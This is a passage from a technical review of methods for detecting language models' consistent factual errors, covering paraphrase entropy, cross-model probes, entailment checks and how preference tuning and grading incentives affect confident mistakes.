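Rewording can expose an error only if the error depends on something the paraphrases change. Suppose the model gives the same answer in all eight samples for each of two paraphrases, but a different answer in all eight samples for a third. The groups then have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64 instead of 0. This could happen with the errors Simhi and colleagues studied, where a different introduction was enough to make a model miss an answer it knew.

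A false belief would survive paraphrasing because each paraphrase is about the same fact. A guess would also survive if it were based on content that the paraphrases preserve. For example, "Whom did Frick dismiss from the police?" and "Which officers did Frick force out?" both suggest corruption as strongly as the original question does. A program that can't identify which Frick the question means can't add the details that might elicit the right answer.

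In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong and colleagues describe a more drastic change, removing words, in a detector based on their account of misleading associations. It compares the model's answer with an alternative, finds the keyword that most affects the preference between the two, removes it, and measures how the remaining keywords affect the preference. If a misleading association caused the error, removing the keyword should shift the model towards the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that most supported it should just leave the model unsure. A classifier trained on these changes makes the final prediction.

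With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUROC was 0.919 on DROP, a reading-comprehension set whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Semantic entropy scored 0.752 there, and three methods based on hidden states scored between 0.826 and 0.869. The detector scored lower on school mathematics problems, at 0.747.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fully explain these strong results. Removing a misleading keyword should help only if the model knows the right answer. On TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues classed 85% of the errors as missing or false knowledge and only 11% as distraction by the prompt, yet their detector scored highest there, at 0.949. The classifier may be using some other difference between right and wrong answers. They also didn't test consistent errors separately, so the method's value for cases like Frick is unclear.

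### Using a second model

If two models make different mistakes, one may notice what the other repeats. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe puts the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and takes the verifier's hidden state. One probe scores the first model's hidden state and another scores the verifier's. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) · s(M) + λ · s(V)

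Here s(M) is the error score from the first model, s(V) is the score from the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on held-out data. If s(M) is 0.2, s(V) is 0.8 and λ is 0.85, the final score is 0.71. The verifier doesn't need to generate any text, so it runs in a single pass.

When probes trained on TriviaQA were tested on SciQ, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's consistent errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Across all eight combinations of model and question set with this kind of transfer, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10. It was smaller, 0.01 to 0.08, when training and test questions came from the same set.

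The gain matters in practice, but it leaves many errors uncaught. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times to each of 1,000 questions and is wrong on 50 of them. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user accepts false alarms on 95 of the 950 right answers (10%). A probe with an AUROC of 0.73 then catches about 17 of the 50 errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.83 catches about 26.

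### How much comes from the verifier

Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ. The first model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the large verifiers, the first model's hidden state added almost nothing, so the method mostly amounts to having a more knowledgeable model assess the answer. Someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model might prefer to have it answer the question directly. With the small verifiers, combining the two probes worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two models provide partly different evidence.

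A verifier used alone needs only the text of the answer, so it also works when the first model is available only through a company's interface. But the verifier's weights must be open, and each new verifier needs its own trained probe. When Cho and colleagues transferred probes between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.48.

### Errors that models share

The case for using a second model depends on how often it would make the same mistake as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The other 90.4% include questions that Llama answered correctly, questions where its answers varied, and questions where it repeated a different wrong answer.

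Even with an overlap of 9.6%, the models' errors may not be independent. Suppose Llama makes consistent errors on 5% of all questions. If its errors were unrelated to Qwen's, it would share at most 5% of Qwen's consistent errors, so 9.6% would be about twice the overlap expected by chance. The overlap could also be higher between models that are closer in size or have more similar training data.

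Comparing the two models' answers directly might catch more errors than a probe. In the earlier example, with the same overlap, up to about 45 of the 50 errors would produce a disagreement. But if the second model also got 10% of the other 950 questions wrong, the comparison would raise 95 false alarms, and a disagreement wouldn't show which model was right.

Models are particularly likely to share some errors. Those trained on similar web text can learn the same misconceptions and become outdated at about the same time. Another model can also make the same guess based on the wording, such as "the corrupt".

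An experiment suggests that models also overlook similar kinds of error when checking text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in summaries of company filings and asked five language models to find them without the filings. GPT-4o caught 72.0%, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five, caught 87.0%. The models caught between 71% and 98% of altered percentages but only between 49% and 86% of altered dollar amounts, because many false amounts were still plausible for the company. These rates don't measure how often two models miss the same figure, but they show why adding judges may not help with a plausible error.

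### Checking an answer against its passage

A document can show that an answer is unsupported even if every model finds it plausible. For the Frick question, an entailment check would work as follows:

1. Combine the question and the answer into a statement: "Frick removed the corrupt from the police force."
2. Find the relevant sentence in the passage, the one with the words "anyone he suspected of being a republican".
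3. Give the sentence and the statement to an entailment model, which estimates whether the sentence implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither.
4. Issue a warning unless the probability that it implies the statement is high enough.

The correct result in step 3 is "neither". Removing suspected republicans doesn't imply removing corrupt officers, but it doesn't rule it out, since Frick could have done both. A program that warns only about contradictions would therefore accept "the corrupt", while one that requires support would flag it all ten times.

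If answers must be supported by the passage, a strict checker could also reject "republicans", which most people would accept, because someone whom Frick suspected of being a republican may not have been one. A lax checker could accept the false statement because it shares most of its words with the passage.

Tong and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a model that estimates whether a document supports a claim, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. They ran it in a unilateral mode, which appears to score only Llama's answer, and a contrastive mode, which compares that answer with an alternative.

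| Question set | Unilateral | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, with full profiles of the scientists | 0.809 | 0.987 |
| TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| DROP | 0.604 | 0.526 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.558 | 0.506 |

The checker was nearly perfect when it had two candidate answers to compare and a profile that settled the question. Its accuracy was close to chance on DROP and on mathematics, where the right answer often isn't stated and has to be calculated. The Frick question is more like the first case because the passage contains the answer word for word, but a normal user would have only one candidate to check.

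Singh and Pawar's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a source helps in catching errors. A program that compared figures with reference evidence caught 91.9% of the planted errors, while GPT-4o caught 72.0% without a source. The first figure is close to a best case, because the program also had the correct answers and the text from before the errors were planted. After three further models had turned the figures into calculations and prose, the same program caught only 67.1%, so it is better to check a short answer before anyone builds on it.

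An evidence check works only if its document is accurate and relevant. If a retrieved text falsely names Oliver Trump as president, the checker will approve the answer "Oliver Trump". If the Frick question comes without a passage, a search could return a page about the American industrialist, and the checker would then warn about both right and wrong answers.

### Access, cost and blind spots

| Route | Access needed | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
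|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's hidden states | Open weights and labelled answers | Very little per answer | Errors that resemble the recall of a true fact |
| Reworded questions | Text only | About 24 answers, plus the paraphrases and grouping | Errors that don't depend on the wording |
| Cross-model probe | The answer's text, the verifier's weights and labelled answers | One pass through the verifier, plus training | Errors the models share |
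| Check against a document | A relevant, reliable document | A search, if there is no passage, and one check per claim | False or missing evidence, and answers that need calculation |

For a question that comes with a passage, the evidence check is the natural first choice because it's the only one of the four that doesn't rely on what a model has learned about the subject. For closed-book questions, the cross-model probe has the best results on errors selected for being consistent, although it has been tested less than ordinary probes.

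Combining signals can help when they miss different errors. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues' keyword detector scored 0.747 alone and 0.821 combined with other signals. The combined score was only 0.015 higher than that of the best single method, which scored 0.806.

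## Whether better models will make these errors rarer

A newer model might give fewer wrong answers but repeat a larger share of them consistently, and detectors might find more or fewer of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how these outcomes can change independently.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong answers that vary between samples | 320 | 80 |
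| Consistent errors | 80 | 80 |
| Consistent share of all errors | 20% | 50% |
| Right answers that are unanimous | 480 | 756 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 14% | 10% |

The newer model makes 60% fewer errors overall but just as many consistent errors. By the earlier estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, this change would lower semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67, and researchers would report that errors had become harder to detect. But someone who trusts only unanimous answers would be misled less often, because more of those answers are now right.

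### Fewer mistakes

Better models are most likely to make fewer of these errors when the prompt contains the answer. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and stronger models are good at finding a phrase in a paragraph. When Tong, Zhang and colleagues supplied the SQuAD passages, at most about 16% of Llama3-8B's answers were wrong, and about 7% of Qwen3-14B's.

Newer tests of open-book answering are harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, in which a model has to write a long answer to a request about a document, relying only on that document. People wrote the requests, and the documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, uses the same test with three language models as judges. A filter first removes responses that don't address the request, so that a model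 can't score well by writing almost nothing. Each judge then decides whether each remaining response is fully grounded in the document.

One unsupported sentence can make an otherwise accurate summary fail this test, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model misreads a short paragraph. They also don't measure whether a model would make the same mistake if it answered again.

Models have also improved when they aren't given passages. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 800 exchanges from real conversations held between April and August 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the responses overall and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. In Althoubi's tests, four open models with reasoning switched on correctly answered about 95% or 96% of the mathematics questions in MATH-500 on a single attempt.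 The questions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but errors on this kind of question have almost certainly become rarer.

### What happens to consistent errors as models grow

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models (3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion). Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models got larger, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the total. The counts are shown only in charts. Tan and colleagues conclude that consistent errors will probably persist as models grow.

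This is the most direct evidence against the idea that better models will solve the problem, but it is fairly narrow. The questions were closed-book trivia and science, without SQuAD, the models all date from 2024, and the answers were sampled only at temperature 0.5. The comparison also shows only the effect of adding parameters within one generation, and models improve in other ways too.

The number of consistent errors can stay the same from one model size to the next even if many of the individual errors change. Suppose a small model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.65 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, all fifteen samples return that answer only 2% of the time. If a larger model gives it a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, they all return it 83% of the time, so an error that used to vary has become consistent. The larger model might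 correct 50 of the smaller one's 80 consistent errors and still have 80, because 50 other errors have become consistent in this way. Tracking individual questions across model sizes would show whether this happens.

Mistakes in the reference answers could also make the count of consistent errors stay level or rise. If 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a small model might reliably give the true answer to 8 of those questions and a large one to 16. The grader would then wrongly record eight more consistent errors for the large model. Tan and colleagues checked 300 grades by hand, but they seem to have tested whether the grader applied the reference answers correctly, not whether those answers were true. Wrong reference answers probably can't explain the whole trend, but they matter more as real errors become rarer.

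### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question differently, by splitting each model's error into a systematic part and a random part. The simplest version applies to a question with two possible answers. If the model is wrong with probability p, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the systematic part and p(1 − p) is the random part. A model that is wrong 95% of the time has an error of 0.95, of which 0.90 is systematic and 0.05 random. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the parts are 0.09 and 0.21. Hägele and colleagues' measure, error-incoherence, is the random part as a share of the total, so it would be about 5% in the first case and 70% in the second. Their main results use a related formula for questions with more options.

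Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On easy questions, the random share of the error fell as the models grew, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Questions about a short passage would presumably count as easy. Each sample used different solved examples in the prompt, so some of the measured randomness would not appear if a detector repeated the same prompt.

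Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the measure. They report that it sometimes contradicts intuition, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. A better model's answers can vary less and still count as more incoherent, because the measure is the random part of the error as a share of the total. A model that is wrong 60% of the time has a random part of 0.24, which is 40% of its error. One that is wrong 10% of the time has a random part of 0.09, which is 90% of its error.

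The objection is good when applied to how much a model's answers vary, but weaker when applied to the share of remaining errors that is systematic, because that share is the systematic error divided by the total error.

Graham and colleagues also sampled current models 20 times on each of 175 questions. They chose questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and used a language model to group the responses into incompatible positions. Responses from OpenAI and Anthropic models had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 responses took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The study didn't test recall of obscure facts, so it doesn't measure how often models repeat errors, but it suggests that current models' answers often vary too little for resampling to reveal much.

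### Repeated errors in stronger models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on trivia questions with audited answers. Its percentages suggest it used about 100 questions. DeepSeek got nine wrong and repeated the error in all three extra samples for four of them. Sonnet got eight wrong and did so for two.

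Six out of 17 is 35%, but with so few errors the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 59%. Three samples are also a weak test, since an answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all three about half the time. With fifteen samples, some of the errors that appeared in all three would not appear every time.

The same experiment gives some reason for optimism about detecting these errors. Agreement among three samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while P(True) had 0.920 and 0.959. If that gap is real, strong models can recognise some errors that they would still repeat. But one badly ranked error can move these scores by more than 0.1, and changing how the prompt asked for the judgement lowered Sonnet's P(True) score to as little as 0.909.

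The results are worse on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran the same tests separately. With GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, 28% of cases were confidently wrong for every person who ran them. Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1's majority answer fell from 46% to 39%, and the content of its most common answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases. A few questions also seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. The 28% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for short-answer questions, which have no options to shuffle.

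### How training narrows the answers

Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and many add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Some also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect base models to make few consistent errors. Ordinary training should make how often a model gives an answer match how often such answers are right. If 98% of a model's samples share one meaning on each of 1,000 questions, about 20 of those answers should be wrong. This holds only on average, for questions like those in the training data, and if the model can in effect predict how its own answers will divide among meanings. The argument extends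 to fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same training objective, but it gives no reason to expect the match to survive preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found a pattern that fits this prediction. The share of TruthfulQA questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. In a series of models built from Mistral-7B, it was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference tuning. But a Llama model that went through both preference tuning and reinforcement learning reached only 0.5%, so the effect depends on how developers train the model.

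These shares also include unanimous right answers, and a model that learns more should be unanimous more often. The shares also depend heavily on the grouping method. In Liu's main test of a tuned model, comparing pairs of adjacent words put all the answers in a single group for 40% of questions, while comparing sentence vectors did so for 79%.

*The Alignment Paradox* compares error counts for base and tuned versions of five models on about 22,000 trivia questions. It classes a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

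| Model | High-confidence errors, base | High-confidence errors, tuned | Share of all errors, base | Share of all errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 1.0% | 16.5% |

Every tuned model made more high-confidence errors than its base model, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The base models saw solved examples in the prompt while the tuned models received a chat format, and the tuned models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate. Some counts also differ between comparisons, such as those for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 50 to 1,768 in the main results but from 92 to 924 in a test of prompt formats. When tuned models received the same kind of bare prompt as the base models, they still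 made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors.

About 68% of the tuned models' high-confidence errors came back unchanged in ten further samples. This is partly due to the sampling settings. The temperature was 0.7, and the nucleus cut-off, which was the same as in Cho and colleagues' test, removes unlikely alternatives.

The effect of model size is also mixed in these counts. The tuned Qwen3-14B made about 1,250 fewer total errors than the tuned Qwen3-8B but about 300 more high-confidence errors, much as Tan and colleagues' trend would suggest. Mistral-Nemo-12B made fewer total errors than the smaller Mistral-7B and less than half as many high-confidence errors, but the developers also trained these two models differently.

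### Why preference tuning might do this

The explanation that *The Alignment Paradox* proposes concerns direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning. For each pair of answers, training reduces the loss

L = −ln σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Δ is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β is a constant. Training pushes Δ higher with a strength proportional to σ(−βΔ), which is 0.5 when βΔ is 0, about 0.05 when it is 3, and about 0.002 when it is 6. This strength never reaches zero, so raising Δ always lowers the loss, even when the two answers are about a fact the model never learned.

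But the pressure fades quickly, and real training runs are finite. In the study's test on Mistral-7B, high-confidence errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the training data to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten, although the model's preference for its top token kept growing. Capping the gap in the loss produced 35% fewer high-confidence errors after eight passes, but only 2.4% fewer after one. The mechanism may be real but not the main cause of the large differences in the table.

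Reasoning can make a model more accurate overall even as its remaining errors become more alike. In Althoubi's comparison, turning on reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut the number of MATH-500 problems with at least two wrong answers in eight samples from 117 to 25. On those problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Multiplying each count by the corresponding chance gives the equivalent of about 44 problems with matching errors without reasoning and 13 with it.

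### Rewarding guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that never abstaining is the best strategy under such grading. It adds that preference tuning can reward confident answers too, because human raters often prefer them.

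This grading also rewards repeating the same guess. Suppose a model estimates that three candidate answers have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. If it samples them in those proportions, it is right 34.5% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, even though that answer is probably wrong. As in the Frick case, the model would give ten identical answers with little knowledge behind them. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about guessing in general, and it is not known how often training has this effect.

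"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on, since adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

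Early results with such incentives are encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A penalty can prevent a repeated error only if the model has some indication that its answer is doubtful. It may have one when it makes a stereotyped guess, but this is less likely when it has thoroughly learned a false fact. Cheang and colleagues' result is consistent with this. When they trained a model to refuse, it learned to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects but seldom those that led to associated errors.

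### Editing the model or adding documents

Wang and colleagues recommend knowledge editing or targeted fine-tuning for low-uncertainty errors. Both require knowing which answers are wrong. That is feasible for outdated facts, because an operator can list the officials who have left office since training. Someone has to find the other errors first. For the newer model in the invented example, that would mean checking 836 unanimous answers to find the 80 wrong ones.

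Editing also can't correct a guess that doesn't come from a stored falsehood, and targeted fine-tuning can have side effects. Graham and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4.1 that had been through narrow training, for example on insecure code. These versions gave incompatible answers more often than ordinary models, and two of them scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower on school mathematics problems. The training was meant to produce bad behaviour, so the results suggest a risk for factual corrections but don't test it directly. Mixing in unrelated data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, so it may be a useful precaution in factual fine-tuning too.

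Retrieval doesn't require knowing the error in advance. For a closed-book question, it can supply the missing fact. But if the right passage was already in the prompt and the model misread it, retrieving it again adds nothing. A second document that states the fact more plainly might help, but otherwise the model has to read better. If models read better, retrieval would also become more useful, because they would misread fewer of the retrieved passages.

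### A theoretical limit on detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether detection is possible in principle. They treat each possible world as a set of true statements. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

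They prove that this is possible only if the detector could eventually identify the actual world from the true statements, which it can't do for most collections of possible worlds.

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can stand for statements. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one last world, every statement is true. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in all worlds except the last.

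1. The detector sees 1 again and again. It must eventually report hallucination, since this could be world 1.
2. It then sees 2 again and again, and must eventually report hallucination, since this could be world 2.
3. The same happens with every later number. All numbers eventually appear, so this is the last world, where the model never hallucinates. The detector has raised a false alarm infinitely many times.

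(Karbasi and colleagues' own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, appears to be a slip. The smallest true number gives that world away, so detection is possible. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

A detector can overcome this obstacle if someone eventually labels every statement as true or false. It then needs to find a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If there is none, the model doesn't hallucinate. This works for any countable collection of worlds, but the guarantee is weak because there is no limit on how long the search can take. If a better model makes fewer errors, the detector might take longer to find one.

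The proof leaves out prompts and assumes clean data, unlimited computation and statements that are all clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so the real task must be harder, but this doesn't follow for every real task. For example, if each question has exactly one right answer, learning that answer also shows that all the others are false, and the obstacle disappears. The theorem also concerns a final verdict on a whole model, so it doesn't rule out a detector that ranks most wrong answers below most right ones. Tan and colleagues' probes, which learned from labelled errors, did roughly that.

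### What to measure on current models

A decisive experiment would repeat Tan and colleagues' count with several sizes and generations of current models, both with and without passages. SQuAD would allow a comparison with the older results, but its questions have been public since 2016, so models may have memorised the answers. New questions about passages written after the models' training would avoid this. For the test without passages, SimpleQA Verified would be a good choice. *Thomson* describes it as a set of 1,000 short factual questions, with noisy labels and redundant items removed.

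The researchers would draw perhaps 20 samples per question at temperature 1, without a nucleus cut-off, and repeat the test at 0.5 to allow comparison with the earlier counts. People would check every answer that appears to be a consistent error against a source, to remove grading mistakes and incorrect reference answers. Testing the base and tuned versions of the same model would help separate the effect of size from that of training.

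The main result should be the number of consistent errors per 1,000 questions, with abstentions counted separately. If that number falls about as fast as the number of inconsistent errors, Tan and colleagues' trend is specific to their models or questions. If it stays level after the manual checks, the trend is real and extends to current models. Users could judge how far to trust agreement from the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. The useful figure for detectors is the number of consistent errors they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

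The experiment would need many questions, because strong models make few errors when they have the passage. If consistent errors fell from 10 per 1,000 questions to 5, it would take about 4,700 questions per model to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The answers are only a few words long, so checking them by hand would probably be a larger burden than the computation.
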